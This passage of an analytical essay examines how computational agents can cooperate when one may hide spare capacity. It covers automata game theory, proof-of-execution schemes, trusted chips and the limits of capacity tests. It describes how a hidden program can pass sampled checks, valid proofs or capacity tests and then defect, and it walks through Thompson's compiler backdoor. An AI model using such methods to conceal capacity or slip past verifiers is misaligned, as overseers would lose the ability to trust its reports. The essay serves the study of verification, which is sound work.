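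1. In the opening rounds, each player plays a "business card", a string of cooperations and defections.
2. The players spend the same number of rounds evening out any difference in payoffs that the cards caused.
3. They cooperate for a while. Then each plays back a combination of the two cards, which it can do only if it has remembered both. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. A player that deviates at any point faces defection for the rest of the game.

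If the cards fill the available memory, no player can both remember them and count the rounds. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this reliance on exhausting the machine the main drawback of the automata approach. For A and B, someone also has to choose the length of the cards to suit the memory they are meant to fill. If A has a reserve, it may be able to remember the cards and still count. Neyman's theorem covers a huge range of memory sizes, but it doesn't imply that one agreement works for all of them.

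Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) also found how much memory rules out cooperation altogether. By Halpern's account, if both automata have at least 2^(n−1) states, defection in every round is the only equilibrium, even when players may randomise. In the other direction, choose a small shortfall δ. If at least one automaton has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where

c = δ / (12(1 + δ)),

then in a long enough game there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − δ per round. For δ = 0.1, c is about 0.0076, so over 10,000 rounds the bound is roughly 2^76 states. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, obtained a general theorem for repeated games that contains the Prisoner's Dilemma result as a special case.

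Storing this many states takes little memory. For 100 rounds, 2^99 states is about 6 × 10^29, but they need only 99 bits, which fit into 13 bytes. That is one bit for each move the other player makes before the last round. Two machines with a gigabyte of memory each, or 8 billion bits, would have defection as their only equilibrium in any game of up to 8 billion rounds. The automaton model ignores the time a machine needs to choose its move and the space its program takes up, so it overstates what a real machine could do. Even so, a shortage of memory seems a poor basis for cooperation between modern computers unless they interact an enormous number of times.

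### How large a reserve has to be

One extra state decides the 100-round game, but in other games even many extra states don't help. In odds and evens, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If the smaller automaton has n states, it can pick a random sequence of n moves and repeat it forever. An opponent that could learn the sequence would win every round from then on.

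Learning it takes an exponential advantage in the number of states. According to Neyman, Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that the larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run if its number of states grows more slowly than an exponential function of n, the smaller automaton's number of states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that an automaton whose number of states is about 2^n times a polynomial in n wins all but finitely many rounds against every automaton with n states. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, place the threshold near 2^n for games with two actions.

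A player with 20 states would therefore be at little risk from an opponent with 1,000, though it might lose to one with a few million. A rough estimate of the opponent's capacity would be enough. But in the 100-round game, B has to know whether A has 99 states or 100. So how precise an upper-bound claim must be depends on what a reserve would let its owner do.

### When memory costs something

An agent may also use less memory than it could because memory takes a lot of resources. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who repeat the game forever, with the same payoffs as in the table above. Each player prefers the automaton with the higher average payoff and, if two earn the same average, the one with fewer states. A pair of automata is a solution only if neither player would want to replace its own at any stage of the game.

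The "grim" automaton cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It has one state for cooperating and one for punishing. When two grim automata meet, neither ever enters its punishing state, so each player can save a state by removing it. But the automaton then always cooperates, and the other player can defect against it without being punished.

Rubinstein proved that no solution gives both players the cooperative payoff of 2. They either defect throughout or take turns exploiting each other. In the simplest version, A gets 3 and B gets −1 in one round, and they swap in the next, for an average of 1 each. This arrangement is stable because a player that gets no turn can keep defecting until it gets one, using a state that its automaton needs anyway.

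In his 2021 paper, Rubinstein describes a pair of automata that avoid the problem. Both defect in the first round, which shows that they can punish, and then cooperate from then on. An automaton without the defecting state would do worse, so neither player removes that state. This works only if the players can't change automata later. If they can, each will drop the defecting state after the first round, which is why the 1986 solution excludes this pair.

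In this model, an agent worries that the other has too little capacity left to retaliate. It would need a lower-bound proof, evidence that the other has at least a certain capacity, because no upper bound would settle that worry.

The result depends on whether players can randomise and how memory is counted. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, subtract a small positive amount from a player's payoff for each state in its automaton and let players randomise over automata. Full cooperation then becomes possible again, along with every other combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) treats tit-for-tat as needing no memory, because it only repeats the last move it saw, but treats counting rounds as needing some. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by any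 positive amount, two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium when the game has a fixed but large enough number of rounds.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) adds a case in which only one player's payoff is reduced by a penalty for using memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. In the 100-round game, their totals would be 197 and 201, respectively. The tit-for-tat player expects this defection but accepts it, because keeping count of the rounds would reduce its payoff by more than it could save. So an agent can sometimes accept the other's extra capacity, provided that its own penalty keeps it from defecting earlier. This doesn't help an agent whose partner relies on a penalty or a limit that isn't real.

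### Limits on computing time

In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) again study an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but let players use general computer programs with limited running time or memory. They proved that raising the limit can destroy equilibria and can also create new ones.

A higher limit can destroy an equilibrium in which one player offers a second player a choice between an easy and a hard option in the first round. The easy option leads to a modest average payoff. The hard option leads to a higher one, but the second player has to keep solving problems that no program within the limit can solve. The second player encodes its answers in its moves, and one wrong answer leads to permanent defection. Within the limit, the second player can do no better than the easy option. With a higher limit, it would choose the hard option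 and earn more.

Dropping the easy option gives an equilibrium that exists only under the higher limit. The best reply is then to solve every problem, which a program can do only with the extra capacity. For running time, the higher limit has to grow faster than the lower one by a little more than a logarithmic factor. For memory, any faster rate of growth is enough. These strategies are artificial, but they show that even a little extra capacity can matter, and that an agreement can depend on the other agent having enough capacity as well as not too much.

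Some definitions of equilibrium assume a limit on players' computing time. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), a set of programs is in equilibrium if no player can do better by switching to another program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This definition does not protect the players from someone who has more time.

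### Predicting an agent that predicts you

B could also try to out-compute A and predict its action. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that this must fail against certain agents. He imagines a chooser who wants to prove a predictor wrong, has all the predictor's data, and can calculate what follows from them before choosing. Suppose the data imply that the chooser will take option 1. The chooser works this out and takes option 2. The prediction is false, so the data either imply something false or imply no prediction at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the chooser computes it independently.

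The program Contrary in the previous section uses the same method against a would-be ideal reciprocator, and it needs more computing time than its target. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both the predictor and the avoider (their name for Scriven's chooser) have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculation, so each needs more time the more the other calculates. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the avoider runs out, it never learns what to contradict.

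A simple case shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let P be the number of steps available to the predictor and V the number available to the avoider. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other has. Then P ≥ V + 1 and V ≥ P + 1, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. If P is larger, the predictor finishes and is right, and if V is larger, the avoider escapes unless the predictor makes a lucky guess.

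Lewis and Richardson accept that for every avoider there could be a predictor with enough capacity, and that for every predictor there could be an avoider with enough. It doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other, and they see no reason to believe it. Letting the avoider take as long as it likes, as Scriven might suggest, doesn't help, because the predictor can then do the same, and neither ever finishes unless the disputed assumption is true. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

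I think their reply succeeds against Scriven, but it offers B no comfort.

B's prediction is safe only if B has more computing time than A can use against it, so B again needs an upper bound on A's capacity. Suppose B cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever it predicts that A will. If A has an unreported fast processor, A can compute that B is about to cooperate and then defect for a payoff of 3. Howard's "superior" forecasting programs have the same weakness.

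### Agreements that extra capacity cannot break

Suppose B plays grim in the infinitely repeated game and neither agent minds using more states. A can cooperate forever and average 2. If it ever defects, it gets 3 once and at most 0 in every later round, so its long-run average is at most 0. There is no last round, so A can't gain by counting rounds and defecting at the end. Rubinstein notes that strategies of this type are stable even against deviations that no finite automaton could carry out, so B doesn't need to know how many states A has.

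A binding program achieves the same in a single round. Suppose A has disclosed its whole program, the program determines A's action, and A can no longer change it. Even if A's owner has a much faster computer and uses it to work out exactly what B will do, the owner can't use that knowledge to change A's action. Scriven's avoider escapes prediction because it can still choose after computing the prediction, whereas a fixed program's action depends only on its code and its input.

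Extra capacity doesn't help the owner before it commits to a program either. If the other side submits Tennenholtz's copy test or a proof-searching program, the owner can't gain by submitting a different program, however large or sophisticated it is.

The program does have to measure its limits in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware. DUPOC(k) counts symbols rather than seconds, so it gives the same answer on slow and fast machines if both have enough memory and time to finish. If it stopped after one second instead, a faster machine might find a proof that a slower one missed. B would then need to know the speed of A's machine, as well as A's complete code, to predict A's action.

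Agents can sustain tit-for-tat over 100 rounds by relying on either each other's limits or binding disclosures. In the first case, B needs to know that A has at most 99 states, because that limit keeps A from profiting by defecting in the last round. In the second, B can read A's two-state program and see that it never counts the rounds. A million spare states would then be harmless if they stayed idle, but they could hold a hidden program that counts to 100 and replaces the last "cooperate" with "defect". To rule that out by checking A's capacity, B would again need an upper bound, this time on the states left over once the disclosed program is running.

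## Check that the disclosed program is the one that acts

Binding disclosures make A's spare capacity harmless only if the program B has read, P, determines A's move. Several methods can give B good evidence that P ran, and they differ in how much work they take and what B must assume.

### Re-running the log

B can run P on the same input and compare the results. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026), this requires all the software tools A used, a computation that gives the same result every time, and about as much computing power as A used.

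A smaller machine can re-run only part of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring the training of large neural networks, has the inspector repeat selected segments of the training from logged snapshots. B could treat A's log in the same way:

1. A divides its run into segments and records the state of the program at the start and end of each.
2. A sends B a short fingerprint of the whole log. If A later changes any entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.
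3. B picks k segments at random, asks A for the records, and re-runs them.

If A has falsified a fraction s of the segments, each draw misses them with probability of at most 1 − s. B therefore catches A with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the log is false, 29 draws catch A at least 95 percent of the time, however long the log is.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried this on small neural networks with ten draws per run. By the formula, at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of the work fabricated should pass. Between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the type of network. Most of the excess was due to chance in the draws, but one fabricated segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, which kept it within the checker's margin of error. The checker needs that margin because graphics chips don't always reproduce a calculation exactly.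 Nguyen and colleagues also warn against revealing the draws during the run, because once A has seen all k of them, it can fabricate the rest of the work without risk.

A hidden program may need to alter only one segment. If one segment in 1,000 is false, a sample of 29 finds it 2.9 percent of the time, and B would have to re-run 950 to reach 95 percent. Sampling is good at catching an agent that skips much of its work but usually misses a single changed step.

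### Interactive proofs

B can check every step of a large computation without repeating it if A answers a few random questions. Many current systems do this with a method called sumcheck. Suppose A claims that the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. A adds up the two cases for y but leaves x open, and sends B the result, 7x + 2. B checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11. They are 2 and 9.
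2. B picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in for x. A's formula gives 37, so A now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37.
3. A leaves y open as well and sends 15y + 11. B checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
4. B picks another random number, say 4. A's formula gives 71. B works out f(5, 4) itself and also gets 71, so it accepts.

If A had claimed 12 instead, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if B chooses among a billion values, the false formula will almost certainly disagree with the true one at B's number. A would then have to defend another false sum in the next round, and B would catch it at the end. With 40 variables instead of two, the sum has about a trillion terms, but B needs only 40 rounds and one evaluation of f.

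Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, used sumcheck to verify whole computations layer by layer. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to the input's length and otherwise depends mainly on the computation's depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Each run catches a false claim at least half the time, so 20 independent runs would all miss it less than once in a million.

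Their theorem assumes nothing about a dishonest prover's computing power. A has to send its formula before it learns B's random number, however large A's reserve is. B can therefore trust the result without knowing A's capacity.

Interactive proofs could also help with the failed proof searches that were hard to certify earlier. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) recalls a classic theorem that a verifier can check any computation, however long, in time polynomial in the computation's memory use and input length. A proof search is slow but needs little memory, because the searcher can discard each candidate before trying the next. In principle, A could therefore convince a much weaker B that a search had failed. However, A might need an enormous amount of time to do so, and DUPOC(k) as written would not accept this evidence because it accepts only formal proofs.

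### Proofs that A can send in one message

A succinct proof makes the conversation unnecessary. A runs P on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that records every instruction and every change to memory in a table. The entries must satisfy a set of equations. For example, the result of an addition must equal the sum of its two inputs. A then produces a short proof that some table satisfies all the equations and matches the stated input and output.

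These proofs have become fast enough for some practical uses. Ethereum, a blockchain, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Kadianakis (2025) reports in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that provers can now prove 99 percent of its blocks in under 10 seconds each. Nine months earlier, the typical delay was 16 minutes. The target hardware costs up to $100,000 and draws up to 10 kilowatts, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025).

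Proofs about large neural networks are generally slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. They also list a company's much faster figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most.

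A also does less computation if B accepts a check of sampled entries instead of a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. Committing to a record of the run took 5.8 milliseconds, and opening each sampled entry took far less. Sampling can still miss a single changed step.

Succinct proofs do depend on A's capacity. When B isn't there to ask the questions, A usually computes them from its own messages, using a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. A dishonest A can try one false message after another until it gets a question it can answer. A security level of 100 bits means this should take about 2^100 attempts. Kadianakis warns that mathematicians have disproved some of the conjectures behind these estimates, so a system advertised at 100 bits might have only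 80. At a billion billion attempts per second, 2^100 attempts would take about 40,000 years, but 2^80 would take two weeks. B therefore relies on an upper-bound claim here too, although a far looser one than "A has less than 66 units of memory".

### Trusted chips

Some processors have an enclave, a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a secret key. The signed statement can also include the input and output. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. P runs at close to normal speed, and B does almost no work.

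B has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the enclave. If A built the chip or has extracted its key, A can sign anything. If B has independent reason to trust the manufacturer, B has an outside premise, but it covers only the enclave, not everything A owns.

Signatures also assume that A can't calculate the key. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography, after AI companies privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The move may be hard for trusted chips. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* notes that the mechanisms that establish trust in a device can be difficult or impossible to replace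 after it has shipped.

### Thompson's compiler

Could B avoid all this by inspecting A's software more thoroughly? Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why reading source code is not enough. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a machine executes, and the compiler for the language C is itself written in C. Thompson's attack goes as follows:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds a secret password.
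2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this, so add a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Translate this source once, install the resulting compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but when the installed compiler compiles the compiler's source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler. Any login program built with either compiler therefore accepts the secret password. B could read all of A's source code, including the compiler's, and find nothing wrong. Thompson adds that the same trick works in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and is harder to detect at lower levels.

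Ron and Monperrus can prove that a given compiler produced a given output from a given source file, and they did so for 252 C programs and source files. But A and B must first agree on the compiler's executable. If they agreed on Thompson's compiler, the proof would be valid, but the output would still contain the secret password.

A proof of execution deals with this better when P is disclosed as machine code, or when B compiles it. B checks the proof against the definition of the instruction set, so a rigged compiler or processor on A's side can't make a false result pass. B still has to trust its own checking software, but it can at least choose that software and the hardware it runs on. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw in a library for the virtual machine OpenVM that let a dishonest prover get a type of false equation accepted, which the developers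 have since fixed.

### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods produce evidence about a run that has already happened. In the 100-round game, A could supply 99 valid proofs and then use a hidden program in round 100. B can stop A from reusing an old proof by adding a fresh random number to P's input each time, but this shows only that the latest run is recent. Similarly, a chip's signature identifies the program that was in the enclave when the chip signed, but A could load a different one a minute later.

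Valid proofs also do not show that P ran alone. A can run P, prove honestly that it returned "cooperate", and still have a hidden program in its reserve that discards the answer and does not cooperate. Re-execution, an interactive proof, a succinct proof and a chip's signature would all correctly confirm that P returned "cooperate".

It is a mathematical fact that P returns "cooperate" on a certain input. B could have learned this from P's code, given enough time, and a proof of it would be just as good if a stranger had produced it. But nothing yet connects P's output to A's move. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scheme, in which a scientist could log one genuine training run and hand in the model from another. They address it by requiring that the logged segments join up and that the last one end in the submitted model. For A and B, the equivalent is to make A's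 move depend on the proof.

### Accept a move only with its proof

A referee that carries out the agents' moves would only need to check proofs, not run the agents' programs as Tennenholtz's shared computer does.

1. Each agent registers its program with the referee, which shows it to the other.
2. The referee fixes the inputs: the two program texts and any random numbers the programs use.
3. Each agent runs its program and submits the move with a proof that the registered program produced it from those inputs.
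4. The referee checks both proofs. If both are valid, it carries out both moves. Otherwise it carries out neither.

A's hidden program can no longer turn "cooperate" into "hold back", because it has no valid proof for "hold back". Even if A has a million times the memory it reported, its move will still be the one P produced.

If A could choose the inputs, its hidden program could give P a false copy of B's code, and P would return a valid "hold back". If A supplied the random numbers, it could rerun P until it got the answer it wanted.

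The hidden program can also block P's message and submit nothing. If the referee treated a missing move as holding back, B would cooperate alone and get −3. The referee can prevent this by cancelling both moves. Suppose cancellation gives each agent 1, the same as mutual holding back, and let p now be the probability that A submits its proven "cooperate". B then gets 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from cooperating and at most 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from holding back. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 0, so the threshold of 0.8 no longer applies.

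The referee could be a blockchain contract, which is a program that many independent computers run and check. Ethereum already works with services called rollups, which process transactions elsewhere and submit succinct proofs of the results to the main chain, as *push0* (2026) describes. A rollup's operator may own any number of undisclosed computers, but they don't help get an invalid result accepted unless the operator can forge a proof. Kadianakis notes that an operator that can forge one can create money from nothing.

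When the referee controls every action that affects the payoffs, B doesn't need an upper bound on A's memory. B also needs no bound on A's computing power if the proofs are interactive and the referee asks the questions. If the proofs are succinct, B needs only a very loose bound on that power, enough to make forgery impractical. B must trust the referee, but doesn't need to know anything about A's machine to do so.

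### Actions outside the channel

In Rousseau's stag hunt, A could register a program, prove that it returned "hunt the stag", and then go after the hare. A referee couldn't prevent this, because it can transfer money it already holds but can't make a hunter stay at his post.

The same problem arises if the referee controls the main transaction but A can do something else afterwards. Suppose both agents prove that they will cooperate, and the referee carries out both moves for a payoff of 3 each. A hidden program on a second machine then breaks into B's accounts, which adds 1 to A's payoff and takes 6 from B's. A gets 4 and B gets −3, although every proof was valid. If holding back would still have given B 2 if A is harmless and 1 if A is dangerous, B again needs to be at least 80 percent sure that A is harmless to cooperate.

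Bringing more of A's actions under the referee's control would reduce the danger. At the extreme, both agents could hand all their resources to a jointly built agent, but B would have to know that A had kept nothing back. B also has to rule out a hidden program that could carry out any harmful action left outside the channel. If B can do that only by showing that A has no room for such a program, B again needs an upper bound on A's capacity.

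## Why performance cannot prove a limit

B could try to find A's limit by giving it work and measuring how well it performs. This establishes a minimum but not a maximum, because A may be holding back, just as a person who lifts 100 kilograms but not 110 may not have tried their hardest. A cleverer test doesn't solve this problem.

### Proving that an agent has enough

A lower-bound proof sets a task that no agent below a certain capacity could finish. Proofs of work do this for computing speed. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested them in 1992 as a defence against junk email, and *Proofs of Space*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, describes a typical version. The sender must find a number that, when combined with the email and put through a hash function, gives a result starting with t zeros. Because a hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, the sender can only try numbers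 until one works, which takes 2^t attempts on average. The recipient can check the answer by running the function once.

B can use a fresh random number in place of the email, so A can't solve the puzzles in advance. With t = 30, each solution takes about a billion attempts. If A returns 100 solutions in ten seconds, it must be making about 10 billion attempts per second. This measures only hashing speed, because special-purpose hardware can solve such puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost.

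The simplest test of memory is to send A a random file and later ask for bits at random positions. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible contents, so it can reproduce at most 2^n different files. If the file has N bits, the chance that A can reproduce all of it from n bits is at most 2^(n−N). If A's memory is 100 bits smaller than the file, that chance is less than 1 in 10^30.

B would have to send the whole file, which is impractical if it wants to test 100 gigabytes. A proof of space lets A generate the file itself:

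1. B sends a short description of a hash function. A uses it to label every node of a large network, where each label is the hash of the labels of the nodes that lead into it.
2. A stores the labels and sends B a short fingerprint of all of them.
3. At each later check, B asks for the labels of a few random nodes and compares them with the fingerprint.

In the stronger of two constructions by Dziembowski and colleagues, an agent can pass only if it keeps storage proportional to the full file or spends time proportional to the file's length at every check. B must therefore set a short deadline. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) explains that an agent with more time could delete the file and rebuild it from the short description whenever B asked.

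The minimum memory a proof guarantees can be well below what A uses. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) notes that current proofs of space need memory on the order of m log m to prove storage of m. In one of Ball and Guan's schemes, an honest agent stores at least N bits, but the proof rules out only cheaters with at most N^(1/c) bits, for some constant c.

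B also has to be right that the task requires the capacity it is meant to demonstrate. For the random file, this follows from counting alone, but for most other tasks B has to rely on a conjecture about computation. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes how several of the best-known conjectures were refuted within a few weeks in October 2026. One was that checking whether any three of n integers add up to zero takes about n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did it in about n^1.9992 steps, which for a million integers saves only about 1 percent, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI and Anthropic then refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. A verifier that had used this hypothesis to infer a machine's speed from the 3-SAT problems it solved could have greatly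 overestimated that speed. Proving such minimums without conjectures is far beyond current techniques. Chukhin notes that for problems whose solutions are easy to check, nobody has even shown that the size of the necessary circuits must grow faster than the input.

Even a perfect proof that A has at least a certain capacity does not show that A has no more. Dziembowski and colleagues require a sound proof of space to reject agents that have too little storage and time. An agent with ten times as much storage as an honest one also passes.

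### A larger machine can imitate a smaller one

Performing a task can show that a machine has at least a certain capacity, but not that it has no more, because a larger machine can always run a smaller machine's program and leave the rest of its memory idle.

Suppose an honest agent has capacity r and another agent has a larger capacity R, with enough extra to run a timer and keep its imitation of the honest agent separate from everything else it does. B observes only the messages it receives and when they arrive.

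1. Take any test that B might devise. B may choose questions at random, adapt them to earlier replies and set deadlines.
2. The honest agent's procedure determines what it sends and when, based on the messages it has received and its own random numbers.
3. The larger agent runs the same procedure in r units of its memory. If it finishes early, it waits until the honest agent would have replied.
4. Suppose both agents use the same random numbers and have behaved identically so far. B, with its own random numbers fixed, then sends both the same question, and both return the same answer at the same time. They also start out identical, so B never sees a difference.
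5. B's verdict depends only on its observations and its own random numbers, so it accepts the two agents with the same probability.

An imitator produces the same record as an honest agent, so any test of that record passes both at the same rate. If B uses a test that passes 99 percent of honest agents, it will also pass 99 percent of imitators, and B can't fail every imitator without failing every honest agent. More computing power doesn't help B tell them apart.

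In the earlier example, A reported 64 units and had 80. It can use 64 of them to run everything that B expects to see. That leaves 16 for the timer and a hidden program, which needs only 2.

Return to the case in which there is a 30 percent chance that A has a hidden program that will hold back, and suppose that otherwise A has no reserve and will cooperate. Let a be the probability that an honest agent passes B's test. An imitator passes with the same probability, so after a pass the probability that A has no reserve is

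0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3a) = 0.7.

It stays at 0.7 after a second test, or even after a millionth test. Because this is below the threshold of 0.8, B holds back even if A is honest.

### What would have to be different

This argument makes five assumptions, and B can learn A's limit only if at least one of them is false.

- **B sees only messages and their timing.** B could instead inspect the machine or meter its electricity.
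- **As far as B knows, A may have more than r.** If B already knew the total, it could ask A to fill all of it. Dziembowski and colleagues mention proofs of erasure, which let a device show that it has wiped its memory, but these assume that the device's space is restricted.
- **The extra capacity covers the cost of imitation.** An agent with very little to spare might reply slightly late. A test that keeps all r units busy and allows no slack could expose a small reserve, but not a large one.
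- **A knows whatever an honest machine would know.** A larger machine couldn't imitate one that held a secret key sealed into its chip, for example, unless it could obtain or use the key.
- **A wants to imitate.** If B paid A more for showing its capacity than A could gain by hiding it, A might show all of it.

B can't establish the first four exceptions from A's replies alone. B also needs some access to A's hardware or some knowledge of it. To establish the fifth, B needs to know what A could gain from a reserve.

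Complexity theorists have found a similar asymmetry in proofs about the size of a set. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) reviews protocols for proving that a set is large and for proving that it is small. Suppose B can recognise the elements of a set but can't count them, and A knows them all. To test whether the set is large, B assigns every possible item at random to one of 100 bins and asks A for an element of the set from bin 37. If the set has 1,000 elements, A can almost always supply one. If it has 10, bin 37 contains an element only about 10 percent of the time, and A can't fake one.

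B can't reverse this test to show that the set is small, because A could claim that bin 37 is empty even when it isn't. Lance Fortnow's known upper-bound protocol requires B to hold a random element of the set that A doesn't know. In a simplified version, B tells A which bin the element is in and asks A to name the element. If the set has 10 elements, the bin usually contains no others, and A is right about 96 percent of the time. If the set has 1,000, A has to choose among about 11 candidates and is right about 10 percent of the time. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) adds that B must keep its random choices secret from A.

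To apply this method to memory, B would need to sample at random from all of A's memory, including any reserve. Sampling only from the memory A reveals would miss any reserve A has hidden.

### When capacity is welcome, and when it is feared

The fifth assumption concerns A's incentives. Economists have studied such incentives in models where a sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know the quality of their goods. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their result, known as unravelling, which is that a sender able to prove any true claim reveals everything in equilibrium.

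Agents that can prove only lower bounds on their capacity can certify fewer claims. Suppose an agent of capacity r can certify "at least s" for any s up to r, and nothing else. Suppose also that A's capacity is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80.

First, suppose a customer wants to hire A and will pay $1 for each unit of capacity it expects A to have. If nobody proved their capacity, the customer would pay $50.

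- An agent with 80 units proves that it has at least 80 and gets $80.
- The customer now knows that a silent agent has 20, 40 or 60 units, so it pays $40. An agent with 60 therefore proves that it has at least 60.
- Silence is now worth $30, so an agent with 40 units proves that too. Only the agent with 20 is left, and the customer can tell what it has.

An agent with 80 would have proved more, so others can read "at least 60" as exactly 60. In this case, lower-bound proofs are enough to reveal every agent's capacity. The same reasoning applies to an agent in Rubinstein's model of costly memory that wants to show it can still retaliate.

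Unravelling can occur even when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst information. Unravelling may stop early if the receiver has only a few possible actions, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses. For example, if a customer only decides whether to hire A, and would hire it with either 60 or 80 units, A has no reason to show that it has 80 rather than 60.

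Now suppose B fears capacity, so A wants B's estimate to be as low as possible. An agent with 20 units wants to prove it has no more, but it can prove only "at least 20", which every other agent can also prove. If the other three certified "at least 40", B would estimate 60 for them and 20 for the agent that claimed less, so all three would switch to "at least 20". Everyone then makes the same claim, and B's estimate stays at 50, as it was before any disclosure.

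*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a condition that accounts for both outcomes. A type (here, an agent with a particular capacity) wants to masquerade as another type if it would gain from everyone believing it is that type. Full revelation requires every type to have a message that no type wanting to masquerade as it could also send. When capacity is welcome, "at least 60" meets this requirement for an agent with 60 units, because only agents with 60 or 80 can certify it and an agent with 80 doesn't want to masquerade as one with 60. When capacity is feared, an agent with 80 does want to, and it can send every message that the smaller agent can. The smaller agent would need a message certifying "at most 60", which it doesn't have.

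A better-known failure of unravelling comes from Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits Dye with starting a literature in which the audience is unsure what the sender can disclose. Take a firm that is worth 20 or 80 with equal probability, and a manager who has a 50 percent chance of knowing which. A manager with good news proves it. One with bad news says nothing, and neither does one with no news, who can't prove having none. Investors who hear nothing value the firm at

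(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 40.

The manager with bad news gains 20 from this confusion, and the one with no news loses 10. An honest A is like the manager with no news, since it has nothing more to show and can't prove that it doesn't. Investors in Dye's setting still learn the good news, but B learns nothing when it fears that A has more capacity.

### Changes that the other agent cannot see

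A reserve also threatens the program equilibria that made cooperation possible under complete disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues define the relevant condition, which they call *undetectable deviations*. A player has them if, for every program it might submit, every observation that program might make about the opponent, and every action, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action.

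Their theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take a pure program equilibrium, and consider the action B takes in it.
2. Let x be A's best reply to that action in the original game. A can switch to a program that looks the same to B and plays x.
3. B observes nothing new, so its action stays the same.
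4. In equilibrium A can't gain by switching, so its original action must already have been a best reply.
5. The same reasoning applies to B. Each action is then a best reply to the other, which makes the pair an equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, two programs can reach any pure equilibrium of the original game by ignoring what they observe and always playing their parts in it.

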